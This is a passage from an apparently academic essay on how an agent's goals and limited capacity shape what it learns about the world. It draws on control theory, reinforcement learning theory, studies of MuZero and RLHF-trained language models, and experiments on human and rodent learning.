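Bensoussan and van Schuppen (1983), in *Optimal control of partially observable stochastic systems with an exponential-of-integral performance index*, solved the problem for linear systems with Gaussian noise. They found an optimal controller that updates a fixed number of quantities, which researchers had long thought impossible in the general case. Its filter has the same form as the Kalman filter but depends on how much the agent minds being in the wrong state along the way. If the agent minds only where it ends up and how much effort it makes, the filter reduces to the ordinary Kalman filter. This is true of the pilot with one move, who has no earlier penalties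 to take into account. The solution also approaches the ordinary one as the risk parameter approaches zero.

Whittle (1981) reported in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control* that "modified versions" of certainty equivalence and the separation theorem still hold for exponential costs. This is compatible with Bensoussan and van Schuppen's conclusion that separation generally fails, because one can still divide the calculation into an estimate and a rule for acting on it, but one can't design the estimator without knowing the cost function.

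None of this requires the agent to believe anything false. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2015) allows for many attitudes to risk besides the exponential one. In its solution, the agent keeps a joint probability distribution over the hidden state and the cost so far. The pilot would record a 50% chance that she is in the shallows with damage of 2, and a 50% chance that she is in deep water with none. A pilot with other values could accept both figures but might have no reason to keep track of the damage. If the cost doesn't depend on anything hidden, the usual update is enough.

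### Signals between controllers

The separation theorem also assumes a single controller that remembers what it has seen. In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen constructed a problem with a linear system, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, but with two controllers that have different information. The best control rules for this problem are not linear.

In one version, a boat starts at a random distance from the middle of the channel, with mean 0 and variance 25. The first pilot knows exactly where it is, but she uses fuel equal to 0.04 times the square of the distance she moves it. The second pilot can then move it without using fuel, but sees only a reading of its position with noise of variance 1. They want to minimise the fuel used plus the square of the boat's final distance from the middle.

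If each pilot has to follow a linear rule, the lowest average cost they can achieve is 0.96. They can do much better by agreeing on a code. The first pilot moves the boat to exactly five metres left or right, whichever side it is already on. The second can almost always tell the side from her reading, and she moves the boat back by five metres. The average cost falls to about 0.40, nearly all of it for the first pilot's fuel. Better pairs of rules exist, but nobody has yet found the best one.

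The second pilot's best estimate of the boat's position depends on whether the first pilot is using the code. If her reading is 3, the best estimate is about 2.9 if the first pilot left the boat alone, but the boat is almost certainly at 5 if he is using the code. Whether the code is worth using depends on the price of fuel, so a change in what the pilots value can change what the second pilot should infer from the same reading. Her inference follows Bayes' rule in both cases, and the first pilot's values affect it because they help explain the evidence.

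A single forgetful agent can be in the same position. Someone who leaves a letter by the front door at night is leaving a signal for himself to find in the morning, when he will no longer be thinking about the post. He can work out why the letter is there only if he knows what he would have wanted to tell himself by leaving it.

### Predicting one's own choices

The belief states that Kim describes let an agent predict what will happen under a given sequence of actions. The courier can use hers to predict how long the bridge will take if she chooses it, but not whether she will choose it. With enough time, an agent can work out its future choices by reasoning backward from the last step. It finds the best last action for every belief state it might have at that point, uses the results to find the best action one step earlier, and continues back to the present. It needs its evaluator to do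 this, but its world model need not contain anything about what it values.

People rarely keep prediction and evaluation apart when they plan. Suppose a man is offered a year's gym membership for £300, and a single visit costs £10. The membership saves him money if he goes more than thirty times, so he has to predict how often he will go. If he enjoys exercise he might predict eighty visits, and if he hates it he might predict five. Either prediction could be accurate, because his liking for exercise is one of the facts he is predicting from. If a warning from his doctor makes him care more about his fitness, he should revise his prediction before he has been to the gym even once. His prediction depends on his current goal, but that doesn't make it biased.

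A designer could still build such an agent with a separate evaluator. The world model would predict only what a visit would be like, and the agent would use the evaluator to work out whether it would go. Replacing the evaluator would then change the predicted number of visits without further learning. But if the world model had learned to predict visits from the man's past attendance, it would keep predicting his old habits after his values changed, and he might turn down a membership he would have used.

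Other people's predictions raise a similar difficulty. If the gym's owner can see how keen the man is and charges him more, the price depends on the man's values as well as his actions. This violates the assumption, used in the result about belief states, that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. To restore that assumption, the man would have to include his keenness in the state, so his world model would have to describe part of his evaluator.

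### The need for a correct model and unlimited memory

Even the pilot's simple calculation relies on knowing how noisy her instrument is. If she thinks the noise variance is 4 when it is really 1, her estimate will be 0.4 metres instead of 1. This mistake raises her expected cost by 0.36 if fuel is free, but by only 0.18 if *r* = 1, because she would then have made a smaller move anyway. An agent with a perfect model has no such errors, but one that can correct only some of its errors has to choose which, and the best choice depends on its goal.

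Belief states also become too large to store. Kim points out that even a simple system with continuous states may require infinitely many numbers to describe the exact belief. Practical controllers therefore use only a limited number of recent observations and actions. If old information loses its influence fast enough, the error in the belief shrinks exponentially as the controller remembers more steps. Kim bounds the resulting error in the agent's expected costs, and the bound depends partly on how steeply costs rise as the state changes. The amount of memory an agent needs may therefore depend on its goal.

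Finding the best action is a further problem. *ContraBAR* (2023), which trains neural networks to summarise an agent's history, notes that computing the best policy over belief states is intractable in most cases. The summaries it describes need only contain enough information to predict the next reward and the next summary, so an agent with limited capacity can discard whatever has no bearing on its reward.

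## How do an agent's pursuits decide what it learns about the world?

The courier at the drawbridge had an accurate forecast, and the boat's pilot knew how noisy her instrument was. Most agents have to learn such things from experience, and much of their experience comes from their own choices. Turner's argument that values shape planners depends on this. The influence runs in a loop:

1. The agent's values and its present world model determine what it does.
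2. What it does determines what it observes.
3. It changes its world model to fit what it has observed.
4. The changed model affects what it does next.

Values enter only at step 1, so agents with different values can end up with different models even if they do step 3 perfectly. This is often harmless, because an agent mostly needs to know about the places it goes. It causes problems when a mistake in an agent's model keeps it away from the place where it would discover the mistake.

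### Mistakes about what one avoids

Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal 70% of the time. A new customer keeps going back until she has had more bad meals than good ones, and then she never returns. Let *x* be the chance that she eventually gives up. There is a 30% chance that her first meal is bad, in which case she gives up at once. If it is good, the bad meals have to catch up by one and then get ahead by one, and each of these has probability *x*. So

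*x* = 0.3 + 0.7*x*²

The solutions are 1 and 3/7. The smaller one is correct because good meals are more common than bad ones, so some customers build up a lead that the bad meals never overcome. About 43% of customers therefore give up on a restaurant that would have pleased them most nights, and they never find out. If only 30% of the meals were good, the same calculation would give *x* = 1, so every customer would eventually give up, even after a lucky start.

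A customer who minds bad meals less might not give up on a restaurant until its bad meals outnumber its good ones by two. Her chance of giving up on the better restaurant is *x*², or about 18%. Her tolerance is one of her values, and it makes her less likely to hold a false belief about the restaurant.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as information restriction*, describe the *hot stove effect*, named after a cat that has burnt itself on a hot stove and won't sit on a cold one either. They suggest that people and organisations often seem to dislike risk and change because learners repeat whatever has worked, though observers usually attribute this to character. A risky option is more likely to turn out badly the first time. Someone who then drops it will look cautious, and an observer could conclude that she dislikes risk when she just hasn't tried the option enough to know how it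 usually turns out.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who don't avoid an option completely but choose it less often when they think it is worse. Suppose 70% of meals at the better restaurant are good. Every customer eats one meal there, then nine more if it was good but only one more if it was bad. Each takes her own proportion of good meals as her estimate. On average, those who started well estimate 73% and those who started badly estimate 35%. The average over all customers is about 62%, but it would have been 70% if they had all eaten ten meals.

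Giving up on the restaurant may still be sensible. If the customer has another place she likes, she loses little by staying away, and checking her opinion would mean eating some bad dinners. Her false belief becomes a problem when her goal changes, for example if she has to seat twenty people and only the restaurant she avoids has a big enough table.

### Learning which beans to eat

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, tested this kind of learning with a computer game about beans that varied in shape and number of speckles. Eating a good bean added ten units of energy and eating a bad one took ten away, but players learned nothing about a bean they refused. The 88 students who played saw each of 36 beans three times and earned five cents for every unit of energy they had left at the end. They then sorted beans into good and bad without feedback. They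 correctly classified 77% of the bad beans they had seen in the game but only 61% of the good ones, where guessing would have given 50%.

The loop explains the difference, because a player who wrongly thinks a bean is good will eat it and find out, while one who wrongly thinks it is bad will refuse it and keep believing it. Another possible explanation is that people pay more attention to bad outcomes and remember them better. To decide between the two, Fazio and colleagues ran the game again with 208 students and told some of them what each refused bean would have done. For these students, the difference in how well they learned good and bad beans disappeared, although they had just as much opportunity as the others to dwell on the bad ones.

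The students who got the extra information judged the beans about as accurately overall as the other group did, but their mistakes were evenly divided between good beans and bad ones. At least in this game, when people learned only from what they pursued, it affected the direction of their mistakes more than the number.

A further experiment varied the stakes for 137 students. For some, a good bean gained ten points and a bad one lost two, and for the others a good bean gained two and a bad one lost ten. The first group accepted 73% of the beans and the second group 63%. Both groups learned the bad beans better than the good ones, but the difference was smaller in the group with more to gain. Although the students probably all valued points in much the same way, the experiment is a reasonable substitute for a test of different values, because two agents with different values also face different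 stakes when they meet the same bean.

The loop doesn't account for all of the students' pessimism. They also tended to judge beans that hadn't appeared in the game as bad. Even students who had seen the effect of every bean in the game did this, so missing information can't be the whole reason. Fazio and colleagues conclude that people give more weight to a new bean's resemblance to a bad one than to its resemblance to a good one.

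### Ignoring what would reveal the mistake

A learner can also misjudge a whole category of things after trying only a few of them. Suppose packages are blue or red, and square or round. Opening a blue square one loses a point, opening any other earns a point, and leaving a package shut earns nothing. A woman opens two blue square packages, loses a point each time, and decides that blue packages are bad. From then on she opens only red ones. Each one earns a point, so her rule seems to work perfectly and she has no reason to notice shape. She never finds out that blue round packages earn a point too. If the four kinds are equally common, she earns an average of half a point per package when she could earn three-quarters.

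Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call such situations *learning traps*. Paying attention only to the features that seem to matter usually makes learning easier, but here it helps preserve the mistake. In their experiments, people reliably fell into the trap despite several changes that should have helped them avoid it. When participants learned the outcome of every option, including those they had passed up, their choices suggested that they attended to both features.

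Children seem less susceptible. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports studies with a similar trap, in which preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults did and learned the true structure of the task better. But exploring can lose points, so an adult who cared only about points wasn't necessarily wrong to explore less. The children may have cared less about points, or more about learning how the task worked.

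### The cost of preparing for any goal

An agent could try to escape the loop by exploring everything before it has a goal. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues worked out how much experience this would take in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In their problem, an agent first explores an environment without rewards. It then receives a reward function, which could be any function, and has to find a nearly optimal policy from the data it has already collected.

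Let *S* be the number of states, *A* the number of actions, *H* the number of steps in each episode, and *ε* the largest acceptable shortfall from the best possible score. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes the agent needs is

for one reward function, known in advance: *S* × *A* × *H*² / *ε*²

for any reward function, given afterwards: at least *S*² × *A* × *H*² / *ε*²

Jin and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves the *S*² growth, though the experience it needs rises faster with episode length than the lower bound does. Preparing for every goal takes about *S* times as much experience as preparing for one, where *S* is the number of states. With 1,000 states, if one goal took ten thousand episodes, all of them would take about ten million.

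To see where the extra factor comes from, suppose a woman throws a fair thousand-faced die a hundred times. If she knew beforehand that she would be betting on even numbers, she can now estimate her chance of winning to within about five percentage points, however many faces the die has. But suppose someone looks at her results and only then offers her a bet that pays if the next throw lands on a face that has already come up. All her throws landed on such faces, so her data suggest that she is certain to win. Yet there are at most a hundred such faces, so her chance is no more than 10%. To be safe against any bet chosen after the throws, she needs a number of throws that grows with the number of faces.

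Each action in each state is like a separate die whose faces are the states it could lead to. With *S* states and *A* actions, there are *S* × *A* dice with up to *S* faces each. An agent with one known goal only needs to learn how good each action is on average, so the number of faces doesn't matter. If the goal is unknown, the agent has to learn the probability of every face on every die, which adds a second factor of *S* to the amount of data it needs.

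Jin and colleagues constructed an environment to show that no better way of exploring could avoid this. In it, a branching path leads to many rooms, each with its own set of dice. A reward function can make any one room the only one worth visiting and reward some faces of its dice more than others. Since the agent doesn't know which room it will need, it has to learn the odds of the dice in all of them.

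Their own algorithm pursues every state in turn. For each state and time step, it sets a reward for being in that state at that step and learns a policy for getting there. It then runs policies picked at random from this set and records what happens. It largely neglects states it can hardly ever reach, because they can't add much to the reward for any goal.

An agent that will have only a few goals would do better to learn what it needs for each one as it comes up. Going by the growth rates alone, exploring for all goals becomes worthwhile only when the agent expects about as many goals as there are states. Jin and colleagues left open whether an agent could prepare with less exploration for a smaller set of goals fixed in advance but not yet revealed.

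These are worst-case results for small *tabular* problems, in which the agent keeps a separate record for every state and can't use what it learns about one state to predict another. Real environments are usually more regular, so a courier who has crossed one bridge knows roughly what to expect from the next. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) describes an algorithm for problems with a particular linear structure. The amount of exploration it requires grows with the cube of the number of features needed to describe the environment, rather than with the number of states. Ten features would contribute a factor of 1,000, whereas 1,000 separate states contribute a factor of a million. The thousandfold figure is therefore a poor guide to how much exploration a person or a neural network would need.

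### MuZero's model of moves it wouldn't make

MuZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, learns a world model from its own games. It uses the model to plan its moves, and the results of those moves train the model further. The model predicts only what matters for the task, such as future rewards, not what the board or screen will look like. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined how well such a model predicts the results of actions that the program wouldn't normally take.

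Researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. At positions the agents reached in play, the researchers compared the reward each agent's model predicted for every possible sequence of the next four or eight actions with the reward the sequence would really have earned. In all three environments, an agent's model was less accurate about sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, perhaps because the agents had settled into more predictable habits.

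Many of those sequences were ones no sensible player would choose, so errors about them might not matter. For this reason, He and colleagues also saved each agent at several stages of training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate about the policy from its own stage. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, early models made large errors about the later, better policies. An agent with such a model may be unable to tell that a policy within its reach is better than its own. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because the models there were tested only five steps ahead.

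In MuZero, a *policy prior* learns which moves the program tends to choose and directs the search towards them, so it acts as the plan generator. He and colleagues replaced it with one that weighted all moves equally. Searching with the learned model then failed completely for the spacecraft and for Breakout. It worked to some extent for the pole, but much less well than the same search with a perfect simulator. They also found that, for the pole, the usual policy prior kept the search among moves that the model predicted more accurately.

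This suggests that giving such a planner a new goal could be difficult. If the plan generator keeps proposing the same kinds of plans, it may not propose what the new goal requires. If it searches more freely, it will depend on the model where the model is least accurate. The study didn't test this directly, because each agent's reward function stayed the same and only its policy changed. He and colleagues also warn that their conclusions may not apply to other designs. A model that also had to predict what the agent would see might generalise better, so some of the errors may come from what MuZero's model learns to predict rather than from its narrow experience. But predicting more isn't always enough, since Nam and colleagues' models made large errors on some new tasks even with exact positions.

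### Language models start with the same data

A language model's training begins outside the loop. Developers first train a *base model* to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. They then train it towards a goal, such as giving helpful answers. One common method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers that people prefer. Like the copies rewarded for diamonds and for rubies, two copies of a base model start with the same knowledge, even if developers then train them towards different goals. The text reflects what its writers cared about, but this affects both copies equally. Training enters the loop during RLHF, when each copy learns from answers it wrote itself.

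Training the copies towards a goal could still make their predictions worse. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Predicting vs. Acting* with two families of models, Llama 2 and OLMo. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. On nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, scientific papers, news stories and conversations with chat assistants, the RLHF models predicted less well than the base models they came from. They did worse even on the conversations, which resembled what they had learned to produce.

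Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on each collection, and the RLHF models still did worse. This comparison comes close to measuring the loss from retargeting. Both kinds of model had the same new goal, predicting a certain kind of text, and the same extra training on it, but the RLHF models had earlier spent some time pursuing another goal.

Li and colleagues suggest that acting and predicting require opposite things from a model. To write a long, coherent answer, a model has to be able to predict what it will write later, but to predict other people's documents, it has to allow for all the ways they might continue. The RLHF models did write predictably. Across a hundred answers to the same question, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in about 60% of them on average. When an RLHF model continued its own text, its most likely next word had an average probability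 of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for a base model.

But these results don't show that the RLHF models knew less about the world. A language model's next-word probabilities are both its predictions and its policy, because it chooses its words from them. Someone who never swears may know exactly when his friends would, so we would underestimate his knowledge if we judged it by what he was likely to say himself. Extra training didn't close the gap, which is some evidence of a deeper change, but Li and colleagues don't claim to have settled whether the models still had the knowledge. They tested only a few models, now old, and didn't repeat the training to see how much the results varied.

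*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) covers more kinds of training. It compares base models with versions that developers have trained further to follow instructions, reason or handle images. Each kind of training made the models' behaviour less like people's, across model families. Newer base models resemble people more closely than older ones, but the gap between a base model and its further-trained version has grown. It is largest in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Telling a model about a particular participant didn't help it predict what that participant would do.

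A model that has learned to reason well may avoid mistakes that people make, and so become less human-like without losing any knowledge. It may still be able to predict those mistakes when asked.

A better test would have a model predict something that it wouldn't say or do itself. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) uses a test of this kind in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At 710 points in the simulation, it fixes the task, the history and the agent's action, then compares the probabilities that the model gives to what really happened next and to a wrong description. Researchers could also use this test to study whether an agent's goals affect its predictions. They could train copies of one base model towards different goals and see whether the copies still made the same predictions about the same actions.

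Developers could also keep the base model unchanged and let the goal-trained model query it, much as Li and colleagues propose. Agents with different goals could then share a single world model that their goals hadn't altered, though each agent would still choose its own queries.

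## What does an agent with limited capacity leave out of its world model?

Two agents can have the same experiences and still learn different world models, because neither can remember everything. Suppose a businessman and an animal-welfare activist visit the same dairy farm every week. On each visit, the price of milk is high or low, and the herd is in distress or calm. These two features are independent, and each is equally likely to go either way. Each visitor can note down only one of them. In the evening, the businessman uses his note to decide whether to buy more cows, which pays off only if the price is high. The activist uses hers to decide whether to send a vet, who can help only if the herd is in distress.

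The businessman notes the price and makes the right decision every time. If he takes up the activist's cause one evening, his note doesn't help him, and he is right about the vet only half the time. The activist is right every time, so changing goals leaves the businessman 50 percentage points less accurate. The drop is smaller if the two features tend to go together. Suppose farmers work their herds harder when the price is high, so that price and distress agree on 90% of visits. The businessman can then treat a high price as a sign of distress and be right 90% of the time. Someone with room for both features would be just as accurate after changing goals.

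The businessman could also prepare for both goals by writing "yes" if the price is high and the herd is in distress, and "no" otherwise. He knows both features after a "yes", which he writes on a quarter of his visits if the features are independent. After a "no", three combinations are equally likely. The price is low in two of them and the herd is calm in two, so guessing "low" or "calm" is right two-thirds of the time. He is therefore right 1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 75% of the time, whichever goal he has. No other yes-or-no note does better on average over the two goals. But if he only ever wants to make money, a note of the price alone would make him right every time.

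The customers who gave up on a good restaurant never saw the evidence that would have corrected them. The businessman sees the herd every week, so his values affect what he keeps in his notes, not what he encounters. His world model still depends on his values through history, since his notes stay the same when his goal changes.

### Models that are right only about value

Many planning programs give each state a *value*, a number that estimates how much reward the agent will collect from there on. They improve these estimates by repeating a calculation called the *Bellman update*:

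new value of a state = average of (reward for the next step + discount × old value of the next state)

The discount is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. The average runs over the actions the policy might choose and the states that might follow. The program takes its rewards and probabilities from its world model, so a mistake in the model affects the calculation only if it changes this average.

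In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) consider a set of policies and a set of *value functions*, each of which assigns a value to every state. They call two models *value equivalent* with respect to these sets if the models give the same Bellman update for every policy and every value function in them.

Suppose the businessman buys more cows. A year later, the herd has a 50% chance of being healthy, a 30% chance of being distressed, and a 20% chance of having been lost to disease. He values a healthy herd at 10, a distressed one also at 10 (it produces as much milk), and a lost one at 0. Leaving aside the discount and any immediate reward, buying is worth 8 to him on average. A model in which the herd has an 80% chance of being healthy and is never distressed also gives 8, as does any other model with a 20% chance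 of losing the herd, so all of these models are equivalent for his purposes.

The activist assigns a value of 10 to a healthy herd and 0 to any other outcome. Buying is worth 5 to her, but under the model that leaves out distress it would be worth 8. A model that suits both agents has to give disease a probability of 20% and health 50%, which leaves 30% for distress, so only the true model works.

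Adding a policy or a value function can never bring in new models, because it gives the existing ones another equation to satisfy. The true model satisfies them all. Grimm and colleagues also work out how quickly the others drop out when the rewards are known. With *S* states, *A* actions, *m* policies and *k* value functions, none of which is redundant, the number of dimensions in which a model can still vary is at most

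*S* × (*S* × *A* − *m* × *k*)

A world model with ten states and four actions has 360 independent transition probabilities. If four policies cover all the actions, five value functions leave at most 200 dimensions of the model free, and ten leave none.

A value function is redundant if it is a weighted sum of others. A model that suits both the businessman and the activist therefore suits a farmer who cares twice as much about profit as about the animals. One could swap these three evaluators without changing the model, but a goal that depends on something else, such as the colour of the cows, might need a different model.

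An agent with a single goal has good reason to settle for a value-equivalent model. Grimm and colleagues show that when a program can represent only a limited range of models, the one that best fits the observed transitions may give inexact values even though another model in that range would give exact ones. They count MuZero among the successes of value equivalence. MuZero has difficulty with policies it doesn't normally follow, as one would expect if its model only has to be accurate for the policies it is used with.

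### A better predictor can be a worse guide

One program might correctly predict 99 out of a hundred features of the farm, from the rainfall to the height of the grass, but get the price of milk wrong. The businessman should instead use a program that gets only the price right, even though it is a much worse predictor overall.

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gave this problem its name. Programmers usually train a world model to predict accurately and then use it to earn reward, which played no part in its training. A more accurate model doesn't necessarily help earn more reward. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys later research and reports that a model's accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the actions it leads to.

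One response is to train the world model and the policy on the same objective. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) uses a lower bound on the agent's true expected reward. A classifier learns to tell real transitions from the model's. The model learns to produce transitions that look real, and the policy learns to avoid states where the model's transitions look fake. An algorithm loosely based on this idea did about as well as earlier methods, and better on some tasks that required difficult exploration.

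This kind of remedy may make the model more dependent on the agent's goal, because the policy avoids the places where the model is poor. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), objective mismatch is often acceptable when an agent has a single task but becomes critical when the environment changes. It may also become critical when the goal changes.

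### When the world keeps changing

The businessman can ignore the herd's distress because he has one goal and the farm stays much the same. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved that an agent needs an accurate model if it has to cope with enough variety in its environment or goals.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, keep the goal fixed and vary the environment. Suppose the businessman gains £1,000 from a new cow if the price of milk turns out high and loses £1,000 if it is low. To find the probability *p* he gives to a high price, we tell him there is a probability *q* that the government will force the price down. He should buy only if (1 − *q*) × *p* is more than 0.5. If he stops buying when *q* passes 37.5%, *p* must be 0.5/0.625, or 80%. We have learned part of his world model by watching where his decision changes.

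Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such changes to recover a *causal model*, which describes which features influence which others, and with what probabilities. The changes include every way of altering a single feature without regard to the others, as well as random mixtures of these alterations. If an agent knows what has changed and always makes the best decision, one can use its decisions to work out the causal model of everything that influences its utility. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, one can still recover an approximate model, with an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall.

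The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, and that the agent's decision doesn't influence the features its utility depends on. The businessman meets the second condition if he is too small a buyer to move the price of milk. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to hold without this condition, but they haven't proved it. The theorem also has rare exceptions. For example, an agent that cares only about average profit could ignore a feature that makes the price more variable without changing its average.

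*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* gives the intuition behind the proof. To keep control of what it cares about, an agent has to know what influences it, what influences those things, and so on. A businessman who profits from a dairy herd has to understand the cows' distress, and perhaps the feed and weather that cause it, if distress lowers their milk yield, but the theorem doesn't require him to know about distress that never affects his profits. His values therefore determine what he can leave out of his model. He can still adopt a new goal with little change to the model if that goal depends only on features the model already includes. Richens and Everitt show that a causal model is enough to find the best decision for any utility defined over its features.

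### When the goals keep changing

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. They show that an agent that is good at enough of these goals must have learned the probabilities of each action's outcomes.

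Suppose a farm robot can push a gate that opens with some fixed probability. We give it a goal it can meet in two ways: ring a bell and then have the gate open more than *k* times in the next 100 pushes, or sound a horn and then have it open at most *k* times. Its first action commits it to one of them. A competent robot rings the bell when *k* is small and sounds the horn when *k* is large. If it switches when *k* goes from 79 to 80, the gate must open about 80% of the time. Richens and colleagues apply this method to every action in every state, using only the agent's choices.

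They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities don't change over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions, can see what state it is in, and doesn't choose at random. Let *n* be the number of steps in the longest goals it can handle, and let *δ* be its failure rate, meaning that its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible. If the true probability of a transition is *P*, the error in the recovered probability is at most

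√(2 × *P* × (1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1) × (1 − *δ*)))

For a fifty-fifty transition, an agent that can handle 101 steps with a 10% failure rate has a model error of at most 7.5 percentage points. Raising the failure rate to 50% increases this limit only to 10 points. With a hundred times as many steps and a 10% failure rate, the limit falls to about 0.75 points. So an agent that can pursue very long goals needs an accurate model, even if it often fails.

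Relative to an event's probability, the bound is much looser for rare events. If a transition has a probability of one in a thousand, the same 101-step agent could be wrong by about half a percentage point, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent in this sense without knowing about unlikely dangers.

Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, its choices put no limits on the individual probabilities. A robot whose only goal is to open a gate on its next move has to know that pushing works more often than pulling, but needn't know whether pushing works 90% or 9% of the time.

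The requirement that an agent succeed at every goal is very strong, so Richens and colleagues tested agents that didn't meet it. They trained the agents on random experience of an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With more training, the agents could handle longer goals, but all of them still failed completely at some. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell in proportion to 1/√*n*, much as the theorem predicts for agents without such failures.

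These results show that two agents with different values can't have very different knowledge of an environment if both are competent at a wide enough range of long goals in it. This agrees with value equivalence, where adding goals also narrows the choice of models until only the true one remains. The results don't show that agents plan with the models one can recover from them. A robot could in principle store a response for every goal, and its responses would still contain enough information to reconstruct the probabilities.

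### What the goals never test

Papers published in 2026 relax the assumptions and clarify what the results depend on. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below a half. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, but the guarantee is weaker. The paper also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough for agents that don't randomise.

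Cifuentes's extension to agents that can't see the whole state holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent might achieve a goal without ever finding out, but it still has to know the underlying probabilities, because its goals refer to the real states. If its goals referred only to what it observes, it might not need to know the world at all. For example, someone who cares only about the reading on a broken gauge needs to know only that the needle never moves. Turner's distinction between valuing diamonds and valuing a grader's verdict could therefore affect what an agent has to learn, as well as which plans it looks for.

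Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires an agent to do well only on average over a set of goals. His proofs treat each goal as a bet. If an agent chooses between two options and picks the worse one with probability *w*, the fraction of the best possible success rate that it loses is

*w* × (difference between the two chances of success) / (the larger chance)

Suppose one option succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%. An agent that loses no more than 9% of the best possible success rate can't pick the worse option much more than 10% of the time, so it must be able to tell the two apart. If the chances are 51% and 49%, an agent that always picks the worse option loses only about 4%, which is within the limit. A competent agent must therefore learn the differences that matter a lot to the goals it faces, and it may ignore the rest.

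Nayebi's results also apply to memory, which the businessman had trouble with. If achieving his goals often depended on whether the herd was in distress, and the stakes were high, he couldn't do well on average with notes that left this out. Under some further assumptions, any two agents that do almost perfectly on the same set of tasks must make the same distinctions, even if they encode them differently. But Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

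*World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that an agent in a world much larger than itself generally cannot meet the original requirement of competence at every goal. It therefore starts from the goals at which an agent is known to be competent, and shows that the agent's model must be accurate about the transitions those goals involve. Similarly, the courier's success on her usual rounds proves that she knows those streets, but not that she knows the ones across the river.

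The number of goals required is also large. According to Nayebi, the proof by Richens and colleagues needs a number that grows with *n* × *A* × *S*². For goals of 50 steps in an environment with 5 actions and 20 states, that comes to about 100,000, before any constant factor. An agent doesn't have to practise each goal separately, since it can generalise from some to others. Still, a person's goals probably don't test their knowledge of the world this thoroughly.

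### What people and rodents leave out

People leave things out even when everything they need is in view. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) studied this in people planning routes through mazes. In their model, *value-guided construal*, the planner first forms a simplified version of the task and then plans within it. For example, someone crossing a crowded room to reach the door might take account of the two tables in his way and hardly notice the piano in the corner. Earlier accounts usually assumed that a planner represents the whole task and saves effort in the search for a plan.

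If he decides to play the piano instead, he will need to represent the piano and may be able to ignore the tables. His representation depends on his current goal, but he can form a new representation by looking around again. He therefore loses much less than the businessman, who can't go back to last week's farm. After a change of goal, how much an agent loses from having a simplified model depends partly on whether it can still get the missing information.

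Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose that people add objects to the model as they need them, so they don't have to consider everything first to know what to leave out. A person starts to simulate what will happen, looks along the path of the simulation, adds any object there that could affect the result, and then continues the simulation with that object included. A program that worked this way made useful predictions while representing only a small subset of the objects. This suggests how goals could shape a model without any separate decision about what is relevant, since the goal determines which simulations the person runs.

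Rodents' brains contain something like a map. In the hippocampus, each *place cell* fires when the animal is in a particular spot. In the nearby entorhinal cortex, each *grid cell* fires at many regularly spaced spots, and many neuroscientists think these cells help the animal measure distance and direction. If an animal's values affected its map, one might expect place cells and grid cells to respond to where the rewards are.

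The evidence from grid cells is mixed. *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations* cites two studies in which goal locations altered rodents' grid-like maps, and reports a similar effect in people searching among concepts instead of places. But *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* found no clear bias towards goals in neurons of the medial entorhinal cortex, where researchers usually record grid cells. *Lateral entorhinal cortex subpopulations represent experiential epochs surrounding reward* found that activity in the medial part changed little around a reward. Cells in the lateral part signalled that the animal was approaching, consuming or leaving a reward, most of them regardless of where the animal was. This looks more like one region tracking position and another tracking reward.

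The hippocampus provides better evidence that reward affects the map. Its place cells fire when an animal is in a particular location, and more of them fire near a reward than elsewhere. In *Reward expectation extinction restructures and degrades CA1 spatial maps*, Krishnan, Heer and colleagues (2022) let mice learn that a reward would no longer come. The mice still engaged with their surroundings, but their place cells were no longer concentrated near the former reward. Across the whole environment, more cells changed where they fired, and their firing became less consistent from trial to trial. Suppressing the neurons that supply the hippocampus with dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, had largely the same effect.

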